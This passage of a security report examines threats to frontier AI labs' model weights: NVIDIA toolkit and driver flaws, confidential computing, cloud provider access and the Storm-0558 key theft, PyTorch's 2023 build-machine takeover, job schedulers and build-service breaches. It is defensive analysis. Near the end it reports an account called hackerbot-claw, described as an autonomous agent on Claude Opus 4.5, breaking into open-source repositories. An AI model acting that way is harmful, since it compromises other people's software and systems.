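The toolkit has had other, similar flaws. Version 1.17.0 fixed one in which links created during a container's start-up could lead outside the container. *CVE-2025-23267* (liyajie, 2025), posted to a security mailing list in July 2025, describes a flaw in another hook, which an image could trick into following a malicious link. *CVE-2026-24260* (Lutra Security, 2026) records another gap between check and use, which NVIDIA disclosed on 1 July 2026 and which affected versions up to 1.19.0. In each case, privileged software on the host was preparing a container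 whose files an attacker might control. This pattern suggests that the arrangement is inherently hard to secure, so a lab can expect more such flaws even if it installs every fix.

### How much of the cloud was exposed

Wiz estimated that CVE-2025-23266 affected 37% of cloud environments, The Hacker News reported. Wiz's estimate for the 2024 flaw was over 35%, while Security Affairs' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw could allow access to the underlying host* gave 33%, from data on more than 100,000 public cloud environments. Wiz sells cloud security products, so it benefits when companies worry about such flaws, and its owner, Google, competes with NVIDIA in AI chips. These interests don't make the estimate wrong, but nobody outside Wiz appears to have reproduced it.

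Even if the estimate is accurate, it is better evidence of how widely companies use the toolkit than of how many an attacker could have broken into, because the attacker would also have needed each victim to run a malicious image. Wiz did not publish a figure for frontier labs, and a percentage of environments does not show how many held anything as valuable as model weights.

Researchers found these flaws and reported them to NVIDIA. Nobody had planted them, and no attacker had altered NVIDIA's releases. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-23266 as of 18 July 2025, only one day after the CVE record appeared. In April 2025, it noted that a proof of concept existed for CVE-2025-23359, meaning someone had shown how to exploit the flaw.

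### What the flaws mean for dedicated hardware

The toolkit flaws are most dangerous on machines that unrelated customers share. Some AI cloud services let customers run their own containers on shared GPUs, so an attacker can sign up and submit a malicious image. An attacker who escapes the container could reach the data and models of other customers on the same machine. In its 2024 disclosure, Wiz warned that the attacker might also use passwords or keys found on the machine to attack the service's control systems.

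A frontier lab usually trains its largest models on machines that no other customer uses, which makes this kind of attack much harder. The attacker must first get an image into the lab's cluster, for example by tricking a researcher into downloading it or by tampering with a repository the lab pulls images from.

An attacker who alters the image used for the main training run and only wants the weights gains little from the toolkit flaw, because code in that container can already read them. The flaw matters more if the attacker controls a less important job, such as a small experiment, on a machine that also runs sensitive work or holds keys to it. Labs limit what each staff member can access, and the flaw can undermine those limits. A lab may also run code that nobody on its staff has read, including programs written by its own models.

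Wiz advises against relying on containers alone to isolate software and recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as virtual machines. A lab with dedicated hardware can get much of the same protection by keeping untrusted jobs off machines that handle weights. The lab then needs to ensure that the separated machines do not share storage keys or administrator accounts, which could let an intruder move between them.

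### Advisories in 2026

NVIDIA continued to disclose flaws at every layer in 2026. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) records a 28 January driver bulletin on flaws that could let an attacker run code and gain privileges. A larger set followed in May. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* lists 14 flaws, and GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA reveal more GPU driver security flaws for May 2026* (2026) reports that 12 of them affected Linux.

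The most serious of the May flaws, CVE-2026-24187, scored 8.8. It was a use-after-free error, in which software keeps using memory it has released, and it could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges. ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, listed another flaw in the part of the driver that runs in the kernel. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing capacity among research institutions, rated the set high severity and considered the Linux driver flaws the most relevant to its members.

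NVIDIA did not fix the May flaws in its 570 driver series, which had reached end of life. A lab that had pinned a 570 driver would have had to move to a newer series and test more changes than a security fix alone would bring.

The worst of the May flaws is local, so an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. In a forum post, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, someone responsible for GPU servers at a financial company asked NVIDIA whether patching was mandatory on a network with no outside connection. Isolation makes an attack less likely, but a malicious employee or code hidden in an approved package could still exploit the flaw. A high-security lab has the same problem, since it must also protect its cluster from code already inside.

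NVIDIA also published a bulletin on the firmware of its B300 data-centre GPU on 24 March, according to Vulners. The toolkit flaw disclosed in July had a severity score of 8.5. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists 1.19.1 as the fixed version. OffSeq, which tracks security threats, had found no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw by 13 November, but its page still listed no fixed version.

The number of published flaws in NVIDIA products has risen sharply. stack.watch, which draws on the US government's National Vulnerability Database, counted 34 in 2024, 174 in 2025 and 418 in 2026 by 17 November. These totals cover all of NVIDIA's products, including many that a training cluster may not use, and the 2026 total also includes flaws in the newly acquired Slurm. Counts for individual products are less reliable. stack.watch attributes only one flaw since 2018 to the container toolkit, which has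 had at least six.

NVIDIA now publishes more software, and more people may be looking for flaws in it, so a higher count does not necessarily mean that the software has become less secure. NVIDIA credits outside researchers with finding many of the 2026 flaws, including two at Seoul National University who reported the kernel flaw that ADGM listed. Either way, labs have more bulletins to assess. Since 1 October 2026, NVIDIA has also published them on GitHub in formats that security tools can process automatically.

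### The 2022 breach of NVIDIA

In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network. NVIDIA confirmed that the intruders had taken employee credentials and confidential company information and had begun to leak them. The group claimed to have about a terabyte of data and demanded that NVIDIA remove the limits on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards and publish its drivers' source code.

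The leaked files included two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates and their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows could still accept drivers signed with them, and security researchers soon found malware carrying NVIDIA's signature. The certificates would have been much less useful against a frontier lab, whose training machines generally run Linux and check drivers with different keys.

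No public evidence shows that Lapsus$ altered a driver or any other NVIDIA release. To do that, the group would have had to control the systems that build and sign the software and go unnoticed until customers installed the altered version. Stealing files is much easier, and Lapsus$ wanted publicity.

The breach shows that an attacker far weaker than a leading state could get inside NVIDIA. Lapsus$ was a loose group that included teenagers, and it often got into companies by using stolen passwords or deceiving staff. In RAND's terms, it was probably no stronger than OC3, the level of a cybercrime syndicate. A state running a top-priority OC5 operation could spend years looking for a way from an employee's account to the build systems. But the breach happened more than four years ago, so it cannot show how well NVIDIA protects those systems today.

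A malicious driver release would be a much greater threat to a lab with dedicated hardware than the toolkit flaws have been, because the attacker would not need to get a malicious container image into the cluster. Installing the update on a few machines first would help only if someone noticed the problem there.

### What confidential computing changes

Labs that rent machines normally have to trust the cloud provider, whose software controls the host and can read the memory of the customer's virtual machine. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to protect the customer's data even if the provider is malicious or compromised. Intel and AMD build these features into their server processors, and NVIDIA first offered them for GPUs with the H100.

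The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the provider's software cannot obtain. The GPU blocks the host from reading GPU memory, and data travels encrypted between the virtual machine and the GPU. The provider can still switch the machine off, but it should not be able to read the weights.

Before sending the weights, the customer needs proof that the GPU is genuine and properly configured. This check is called attestation, and for the GPU it works as follows:

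1. The GPU measures its firmware and settings by computing hashes of them.
2. It signs a report of the measurements with a private key that is unique to the chip.
3. The customer uses NVIDIA's certificates to confirm that the signature came from a genuine NVIDIA GPU.
4. The customer compares the measurements with the values that NVIDIA publishes for approved firmware.
5. If everything matches, the customer releases the key that decrypts the weights.

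The customer relies on NVIDIA to design the chip, write the firmware, issue the certificates and publish the approved values. If an attacker altered the firmware before NVIDIA signed it and calculated those values, the measurements would match and the check would succeed. NVIDIA's driver and CUDA libraries also run inside the protected virtual machine, where they handle the data before it is encrypted for the GPU. The customer must also trust the maker of the main processor, for similar reasons.

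Confidential computing would limit the damage from some toolkit flaws. If the toolkit runs inside the protected virtual machine, an attacker who escapes from a container gets control of that virtual machine but not of the host or other customers' virtual machines. Other containers inside the same virtual machine would still be at risk, so a lab would need to run sensitive jobs in their own virtual machines.

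A lab that owns its data centre has no outside cloud provider to exclude from the trusted set, but confidential computing can still protect the weights from some of the lab's own administrators or from an intruder who has taken over the host. To remove NVIDIA from the trusted set, the lab would have to train on another company's chips and trust that company instead.

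## The clouds that host frontier models

Even when a lab rents whole servers or buildings for its exclusive use, the cloud provider still has several ways to access the hardware.

### What a provider can see and change

The cloud's identity system checks who is making a request before the control plane starts a server or opens a stored file. An intruder who gets that system to accept a forged identity for an engineer can do whatever that engineer could, without the engineer's password or laptop.

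Each server also has a management controller, a small separate computer on its circuit board with its own firmware and network connection. It works even when the server is switched off, and providers use it to restart machines, install operating systems and update firmware remotely. Someone who controls it may not be able to read a running job's memory, but may be able to restart the server with altered software running beneath the lab's own. Machines in large clusters often fail, so one more restart might not attract attention. A lab can reduce this risk by giving a machine access to the weights only after it proves, through attestation, what software it started.

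Labs often keep model weights, and checkpoints from unfinished training runs, in the cloud provider's storage. Providers generally encrypt this storage, which protects the data if someone steals a disk. Encryption offers much less protection against an intruder in the provider's systems if the provider also holds the keys. A lab can set its own rules for a key in the provider's key service, but it relies on the provider's software to enforce them. A lab can refuse requests to use a key more reliably if it keeps the key in its own hardware, outside the cloud.

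The provider usually runs the network too. During training, chips constantly exchange intermediate results and, in many training methods, pieces of the weights. This traffic is often unencrypted because encryption would slow it down, so whoever controls the switches could in principle copy it. The provider's network rules also determine which outside addresses the cluster can reach. If a lab relies on those rules to limit how fast data can leave, an intruder in the control plane could relax them.

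How much of this applies depends on what the lab rents.

| Arrangement | What the provider controls | Main remaining risks |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines | The software that divides up each server, and everything beneath it | The provider can read the machine's memory unless confidential computing prevents it; other customers may share the server |
| Dedicated servers | Control plane, management controllers, network, building and usually storage | Altered firmware, a restart with altered software, or changes left by a previous customer |
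| The lab's own data centre | Nothing, though equipment makers and contractors may have access | The lab's own mistakes, its administrators and its equipment suppliers |

A previous customer can leave altered firmware on a rented server. In 2019, researchers at the security company Eclypsium rented a dedicated server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to its management controller's firmware and returned the server. When they rented the same machine again, the change was still there. IBM responded by reinstalling the firmware between customers.

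A lab with its own data centre avoids this problem but has to do the security work that a cloud provider would otherwise do. It may also still use a cloud company for email, documents and staff logins, so an intruder at that company could reach the lab through those services without accessing its training machines.

### The Storm-0558 intrusion

In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read Microsoft customers' email. The fullest public account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which links the group to the Chinese government. The board was a government body that included private experts.

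When a user logs in to a cloud service, the identity system issues a token, a digitally signed statement of who the user is. Other services check the signature and let the user in. Anyone who has the signing key can therefore create valid tokens for every user the key covers.

Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but staff replaced these keys by hand, and the company stopped replacing them altogether that year after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. Microsoft had no automatic alert for old keys, so this key still worked two years later.

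Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for businesses, governments and other organisations, should have rejected tokens signed with a consumer key. It accepted them because Microsoft had started publishing its consumer and enterprise keys through one shared service, at customers' request, without adequately updating its token-checking software to distinguish between them. Together, the stolen key and this flaw gave Storm-0558 access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

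The group read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The attackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The compromise had far greater reach than these figures show, and Microsoft believes the group limited its targets partly to avoid detection.

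The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. On 15 June 2023, the department's security team noticed unusual access to its mail systems, and the next day a detection rule the team had written raised several alerts. The rule relied on a detailed log that came only with a more expensive licence, and few if any other victims had that licence. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or compromised devices, and took ten days after the department's report to work out that someone was forging tokens. It could not give past logs to victims who had not already been paying for them.

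Microsoft never established how or when the group got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, and in September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It later found no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct its public statement until March 2024. Microsoft also suspects, without direct evidence, a connection to a 2021 intrusion in which Storm-0558 entered its corporate network through the compromised device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. The board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

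The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, partly because other large providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google had redesigned its identity system to record tokens, where possible, in a database when it issued them, so a forged token would have no matching record. AWS had customers sign each request with a signature that authorised only that action. Oracle required each customer to have its own key pair. These descriptions come from the companies' own briefings to the board, but they show that a provider can design its identity system so that one stolen key does not open every customer's account.

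### What Microsoft has changed

Microsoft revoked the key in late June 2023, fixed the flaw and replaced its other signing keys. In September 2024, it announced that it had moved the keys for both consumer and enterprise accounts to hardware security modules and set them to change automatically (Microsoft, 2025). These modules can sign a token without releasing the key. An intruder who took over the signing service might still be able to request false tokens, but would find it much harder to steal the key and use it elsewhere.

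Microsoft then moved the signing service for consumer accounts to confidential virtual machines and began moving the enterprise service. Microsoft's security chief, Charlie Bell, says in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025) that these changes address the methods "we suspect the actor used". Microsoft doesn't know how the group stole the key, so it cannot be sure the changes would have prevented the theft.

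The changes are part of the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme that Microsoft announced in November 2023. In April 2025, Microsoft said five of the programme's 28 objectives were close to completion. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as achieved, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant logins now protect 99.97% of the company's user and device pairs, and that default settings stop 83% of its software pipelines from fetching packages from unapproved sources. About one pipeline in six still lacks this protection, which matters because many other companies install Microsoft's software.

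Robert Joyce, a member of the review board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its basic security. But the progress figures come from Microsoft itself, and the US government dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

### The Exchange Online outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Exchange Online failed worldwide, along with the Microsoft 365 services that depend on it. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Microsoft said it was not a cyberattack.

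Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026) describes how three problems combined to cause the outage. In July, Microsoft had begun installing a software change on the gateway servers that direct its network traffic. The change contained a defect that appeared only under certain loads and was worst on newer machines, but Microsoft had tested mainly on older ones. About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft Teams switched its traffic to the same gateways. Nearly 14% of the gateways' capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. As servers stopped responding, Microsoft's systems sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

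NDTV Profit's *'Recovery Is Underway'* (2026) says the outage also reportedly disrupted connectors that OpenAI and Anthropic use to link their AI products to other services. The reports do not describe any damage to training runs or theft of data. Microsoft queued the delayed emails and delivered them later, so customers lost none, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

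In 2023, the service kept working while intruders read some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and most victims noticed nothing. The same service's failure in 2026 was obvious to almost everyone, but no outsider gained access to anything. A second email provider would have helped a customer keep working in 2026, but it would not have protected messages already stored with Microsoft in 2023.

Efforts to prevent outages can make security breaches more likely. Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer signing keys because doing so had been linked to an outage, which left a 2016 key valid for the hacking group Storm-0558 to use.

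A failure in a cloud provider's control plane, the software that starts and manages servers, can disrupt a lab that rents its cluster. On 20 October 2025, a timing error in the system that manages internet addresses for Amazon's DynamoDB database disrupted AWS's largest group of data centres. InfoQ (2025) reports that customers had trouble starting new servers, and ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) found that the disruption lasted over 15 hours. A training run already under way might survive such an outage, but the lab could struggle to replace any machine that failed.

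Customers tend to learn more about outages than about security flaws. AWS promises a public summary whenever a significant percentage of control-plane requests fail with broad effects on customers. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that cloud providers do not always disclose flaws they fix in their own systems when customers don't need to install a patch. A lab may therefore have a much more complete record of its provider's reliability than of its provider's security.

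### From mailboxes to training clusters

Storm-0558's attack might not have worked against a training cluster. Email services have to accept connections from phones and laptops all over the world, while a lab can let only a few machines and staff access its weights. Copying terabytes of weights would also take longer than downloading a mailbox and be easier to notice. Microsoft found no sign that the group used the key outside Exchange Online.

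According to the board, the stolen key could also have opened other Microsoft applications, and other companies' applications that used Microsoft logins, if they accepted tokens signed with it. A cloud's control plane also relies on the identity in each request. If one signing key covered the administrators of several labs, someone who stole it could try to reach all of their storage without finding a flaw in any lab's own software.

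Research secrets would probably be more exposed than model weights, because staff discuss experiments in email and shared documents. A lab could keep its weights in a well-protected cluster and still lose the ideas behind its next model through an ordinary office account.

The State Department's experience also suggests that a lab should ask its provider for detailed access logs. The department could detect the intrusion because it had such logs and three years of experience looking for unusual access to mailboxes. The board recommended that customers get logs of every access to their business data, including access by the provider, without extra charge and for at least six months. A lab that logs only what its own staff do may not see someone acting with the provider's authority.

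### The case for large clouds

Large providers can argue that few customers could match their security. They employ specialists in areas such as hardware, identity and detection, and can spread the cost over many customers. The board's report partly supports this. Google rebuilt its identity system after Chinese attackers breached the company in 2009, and a lab building its own system would have to learn many of the same lessons, possibly from its own breaches.

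Large providers also have more sites to move work to. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that drone strikes damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March. AWS customers moved their workloads to other Amazon sites. A lab with only its own single data centre would have had nowhere to move its work, though moving a large training run between sites would be difficult for anyone.

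But an attacker who breaks into a large provider can reach many customers at once. The board made this point about cloud companies in general. Storm-0558 also showed that a provider's size does not guarantee good security. Microsoft had far more resources than most of the affected customers, yet a customer found the intrusion first.

Both arguments can be right, because a shared provider can reduce the average loss while making the worst case more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five labs would have a 10% chance of a serious breach in a year if it ran its own systems, and that a provider they all shared would have a 2% chance. If a breach of the provider exposed all five, sharing would reduce the expected number of labs breached each year from 0.5 to 0.1. But the chance of all five suffering a breach in the same year would rise from 0.001%, if the separate breaches were independent,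 to 2%. A shared provider would also attract more determined attackers.

A provider can limit this worst case by giving each customer separate keys and isolating the systems that hold them. A lab choosing a cloud therefore needs to know how much an attacker could access with one stolen key or administrator account, as well as how large the provider's security team is.

### Smaller GPU clouds

Labs also rent from companies that specialise in AI computing, such as CoreWeave, but there is less public evidence about how well these companies protect their customers. The board's comparison of identity systems covered Microsoft, Google, AWS and Oracle, and none of the specialist companies has had a comparable public investigation.

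A newer company doesn't have to maintain anything like Microsoft's consumer identity system, which was more than 20 years old, and it may have fewer services for an intruder to move between. But it is likely to have a smaller security team, and it may lease its buildings from another company, whose staff then have physical access to the servers. Standard security certificates give customers some assurance, but certification doesn't test whether a company could withstand a state attacker with years to prepare.

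Like OpenAI, Anthropic rents from a competitor. In May 2026, it agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceX, according to ITPro's *‘AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on’* (2026). SpaceX also owns xAI, whose Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude.

On the morning of 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all suffered outages, a combination that Walker (2026) described as unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. SpaceX confirmed a failure at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", without naming them. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and OpenAI blamed a routing error. AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) notes that no common cause had been publicly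 confirmed.

Even if the Memphis failure interrupted Claude, that would not show that SpaceX could read Anthropic's models. Whether it could depends on who controls the management controllers, the network and the encryption keys at Colossus 1, and neither an outage nor a rental announcement reveals who does.

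## PyTorch and the tools that schedule training jobs

A lab chooses its framework and scheduler whether it rents or owns its machines. Both tools are usually open-source projects that outsiders contribute to, so the lab's security also depends on how those projects review and publish code.

### What PyTorch does during training

In PyTorch, a model's weights are large arrays of numbers in the GPUs' memory. The training program feeds the model a batch of data, and PyTorch calculates the model's predictions and how wrong they are. It then works backwards through the calculation to find each weight's gradient, which shows how a small change in that weight would affect the error. In the simplest training method, PyTorch then updates every weight as follows:

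new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Updating a weight during training requires its actual value. In plain gradient descent, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.498. Frontier labs use more elaborate formulas, but these also need the actual value. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers exist but are far too slow for training at this scale. The weights therefore stay readable in memory throughout the run, and malicious code inside PyTorch could copy them or slightly distort each update. Confidential computing doesn't prevent this, because PyTorch runs inside the protected virtual machine.

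To move gradients and weights between machines with NVIDIA chips, PyTorch usually uses NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library. PyTorch's *Security Policy* warns that the framework's distributed computing features accept connections from anywhere and send messages unencrypted. Anyone who can reach the network can run code with the same privileges as the training program. The policy does not classify this as a vulnerability because the features are intended only for internal networks. One compromised machine on the training network could therefore let an attacker take over the whole job.

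PyTorch also relies on compilers, which turn a description of a calculation into instructions for a chip. Triton, which OpenAI released as open source, is an important one. A malicious compiler could add instructions that don't appear in the code reviewers read. PyTorch's release engineers must settle on a Triton version for each release at least a week before they start preparing it, so a compromised version could reach PyTorch's users through a routine update.

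### The authority of a scheduler

A scheduler needs broad permissions because it acts on behalf of every user of the cluster.

NVIDIA now owns the main developer of Slurm, which has a central controller and a background program on each machine. The background program normally runs as root, the Linux administrator account, so that it can start each job under the account of the person who submitted it. An intruder who took over the controller could start a job under the account of a researcher with access to the weights, and the storage system would give that job the same access.

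Kubernetes also has a central server, which receives requests to start or change containers, and an agent on each machine that carries them out, normally as root. Kubernetes stores passwords and keys and passes them to the containers that need them. Someone with full administrator rights can read all these secrets and start a container that controls its host machine. Criminals already look for this access. In March 2026, malware in LiteLLM, a popular Python package, collected Kubernetes secrets and tried to spread across clusters, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026).

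Ray divides a Python program's work among many machines and often runs on top of Kubernetes or Slurm. It usually has only the permissions of the account that started it, so an intruder who gets into Ray doesn't automatically control the machines. But Ray runs whatever code its users send it, and its developers advise using it only on a trusted network. If Ray is running the training job, the intruder can read the weights without further permissions.

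Attestation can help keep an intruder in the scheduler away from the weights, but the intruder could still stop jobs or delay them.

### From a proposed change to a published package

PyTorch, which began at Meta, is now part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects. Anyone can propose a change. PyTorch's release instructions and security policy describe how that change reaches users:

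1. A contributor submits the change as a pull request. If the contributor is not a member of the project, someone must approve the automated tests before they run.
2. Reviewers examine the change. A public file lists who can approve changes to each part of the code.
3. A program called the merge bot checks that the right people have approved the change and adds it to the main branch, the shared current version. Only the bot and the repository's administrators can do this.
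4. Release engineers copy a tested version of the main branch into a release branch. The release engineering team reviews any fixes that developers add to it later.
5. Someone with the necessary permissions adds a tag to the release branch, which automatically starts the builds. Each build runs from scratch on a cloud machine that the project gives up afterwards.
6. The project tests the resulting packages, called release candidates.
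7. Staff copy the approved packages to PyTorch's download site and then to PyPI. They need access to PyTorch's AWS account and its PyPI project, as PyTorch's notes on its release scripts specify.

Some of these people work for a frontier lab. Talman (2024), a Meta engineer, presented the release process at that year's PyTorch Conference. Meta's rivals therefore rely on a framework that Meta's staff still help to publish.

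Reviewers check code proposed for PyTorch, but an attacker who controls a release build machine could avoid that review by altering the package without changing the source code. PyTorch's release steps include testing the finished packages but not independently rebuilding them to check that they match the source.

### The 2023 takeover of PyTorch's build machines

In 2023, the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan took over some of the machines that tested PyTorch's code, a demonstration they described publicly in January 2024. They exploited a weakness in how PyTorch had set up its own machines. Attackers have also broken into commercial services for building and testing code, such as CircleCI, which runs builds, and Codecov, which reports how much of the code the tests cover.

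PyTorch tests much of its code on specialised hardware. Testing code involves running it, so anyone who can start a test can run code on the machine. PyTorch required approval for tests from first-time contributors, but not from anyone who had already had a contribution accepted, however trivial. PyTorch also reused the machines between jobs, so an intruder could stay on one and wait for a job with more privileges.

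SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* reports that researchers obtained access tokens for more than 93 PyTorch repositories, many of them private, with administrator rights over several. They also obtained keys to PyTorch's AWS storage. An attacker with this access could have uploaded malicious releases to GitHub and AWS, and might have been able to add code to the main branch, though the researchers did not try this. They changed only the title of one release to prove their point.

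The researchers did not know which users received files from the AWS storage. PyTorch's release instructions suggest there could have been many, because staff copy finished packages from AWS to PyPI. But the researchers did not show that an altered package would have passed the project's checks.

The researchers reported the problem to Meta on 9 August 2023. On 16 October, Meta told them it considered the issue mitigated, and they replied that it was not fully fixed. Meta paid them $5,000 in December, plus 10% for the delay. PyTorch had already had a warning earlier that year, when another researcher, Marcus Young, ran code on one of its machines. He received $10,000, although he did not look for credentials.

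Stawinski and Khan recommended requiring approval for every outside contributor's tests and running each job on an isolated machine that the project then discards. They say PyTorch initially chose other controls instead of the stricter approval rule. They did not examine the new setup closely enough to judge it.

No public evidence shows that anyone exploited the weakness to alter a release. But the researchers could delete the logs of their own tests, so an absence of suspicious logs would not rule out an earlier intruder.

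### Release security in 2025 and 2026

PyTorch added build-security rules to its policy in 2024, in a change titled *Document CI/CD security philosophy*. Some of the rules may describe existing practice, but they address most of the weaknesses the researchers exploited.

| Weakness in 2023 | Rule in the later policy |
|---|---|
| Earlier contributors could start tests without approval | Someone must approve tests for contributors who are not members |
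| Intruders could stay on test machines between jobs | Release builds and merges run only on machines that handle a single job |
| The repository's stored secrets included keys for uploading releases | Upload credentials stay out of the repository, and staff complete the release by hand |
| A stolen token could replace files on GitHub's release page | PyTorch publishes no packages there |

Some test machines still run unrelated jobs one after another. PyTorch's maintainers acknowledge that an intruder could take one over, so they try to keep valuable credentials off those machines. They also readily give regular contributors write access to the repository so that fewer tests need approval. An attacker who spent months making useful contributions might gain that access, but would still need a reviewer's approval to change the main branch.

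Doing the final upload by hand protects the credentials but may make a release harder to trace. PyPI lets publishers attach attestations, which are signed statements about where a package came from. According to PyPI's *Producing attestations*, a publisher must first set up Trusted Publishing, in which a supported build service proves its identity to PyPI. PyTorch's upload instructions do not mention attestations. A user can confirm that a package is the one PyTorch put on PyPI, but may have no signed proof of which build produced it.

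The PyTorch project also planned seven main releases for 2026, up from four in 2025. It publishes patch releases only for the newest main version, so a lab that stays on an older one must either upgrade or adapt later fixes to its version itself. The faster schedule gives a lab about two months, instead of three, to assess each version before the next one arrives.

The PyTorch Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that runs PyTorch, has set up working groups on security and build infrastructure. It also hosts Ray, and in April 2026 it took over Safetensors, Hugging Face's file format for model weights (Linux Foundation, *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project to Secure AI Model*, 2026). Some older formats can run code when a program opens the file, which Safetensors is designed to prevent. This protects a lab that loads somebody else's model, but it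 doesn't protect against a malicious copy of PyTorch.

In the most recent published audit, in January and February 2026, the security company Trail of Bits examined ExecuTorch, PyTorch's software for running models on phones and other devices (Woeste, 2026, *PyTorch ExecuTorch Audit Complete!*). OSTIF, the non-profit that arranged the audit, lists 42 security findings, eight of them high severity. The auditors concentrated on how ExecuTorch handles model files, so their results also cannot show whether PyTorch's release process is secure.

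Other projects have had similar problems with their build systems. Praetorian, the security company where Stawinski worked, says the wider research produced dozens of reports and over $250,000 in rewards. Attackers can now automate part of the search, so projects can no longer assume that nobody will have time to find a weak setting. InfoQ (2026) reports that in late February 2026 an account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, targeted seven open-source repositories. It ran its own code in five of them, using a different technique each time.

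### How far a malicious release would spread

No malicious stable release of PyTorch is publicly known. In June 2026, the security vendor Corgea listed 45 vulnerabilities and no malware in PyTorch's main package, though such a list can include only what someone has discovered.

In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package to PyPI with the same name as a Triton package that PyTorch's nightly builds (daily test versions) required, and pip installed it instead of the genuine copy on PyTorch's own site. PyTorch said that Linux users who installed a nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package, which could send out login keys and other files smaller than 100 kilobytes. It said stable releases were unaffected.

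The reach of a malicious stable release would depend on where the attacker inserted the code. If the attacker altered only the finished package on PyPI, a lab that builds PyTorch from source would not receive the malicious code. Malicious code in the public source could reach that lab only after the lab adopted the affected version. Large labs can also keep private versions with their own changes, which might stop the malicious code from working.

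Labs don't all update at the same time either. A team may keep one version throughout a long training run, because a change partway through could introduce errors. Some users lag much further behind. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, still distributed PyTorch 2.6 in November 2025, ten months after its release and after three newer versions had come out. If one lab discovered malicious code soon after installing it, the others might have time to avoid it, but code that stayed hidden for a year could reach most of them.

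A lab's ordinary research machines are probably more exposed than its main training cluster. Researchers running small experiments often install ready-made packages, and may do so as soon as a new version appears. Their machines may not hold the weights of a frontier model, but could contain research code or passwords for better-protected systems.

PyTorch is also less widely used among frontier labs than its popularity suggests. Google uses JAX for Gemini, and xAI was also using it in 2023. A malicious PyTorch release would have no direct path into a Gemini training run, although Google still has some exposure because its Android project keeps its own copy of PyTorch's source code. For xAI, using JAX means depending on a framework from Google rather than Meta, both of which are competitors. JAX also uses NVIDIA's communication library on NVIDIA's chips, so a compromise of that library could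 affect xAI as well as the labs that use PyTorch.

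## Codecov, CircleCI and tj-actions: breaches of shared build platforms

Attackers broke into Codecov, CircleCI and tj-actions between 2021 and 2025 and collected passwords and keys from other people's builds, whereas the researchers who took over PyTorch's test machines in 2023 only wanted to demonstrate a weakness.

### Why build services hold keys

When a developer submits a change, a CI/CD service copies the code to a machine called a runner, installs the packages the code needs, runs the tests and sometimes publishes the result. The runner may need a password or key to read a private repository, fetch data from cloud storage or upload a package to a registry. Nobody is present to type one in, so developers store these credentials, known as secrets, with the service in advance.

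Build services encrypt the secrets they store, but a job can't log in with an encrypted password. GitHub therefore decrypts a secret when a build script needs it, according to the security company Snyk. Many services pass secrets to the job as environment variables, which any program in the job can normally read. Those programs usually include packages and actions written by strangers. An attacker can collect secrets from every customer whose build runs an altered package or action, or take the stored secrets directly by breaking into the service itself.

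GitHub describes a new pattern of attacks on open-source software that centres on stolen secrets. Attackers use the secrets to publish malicious packages from their own machines and to get into other projects, where they find more secrets. At a frontier lab, a build job might hold a key to the storage for the lab's container images. An intruder with that key could change what the training cluster runs without breaking into the cluster.

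### Codecov, January to April 2021

Codecov's customers used a script called the Bash Uploader to send test-coverage results from their builds to Codecov. Many builds downloaded the script from Codecov's website and ran it immediately.

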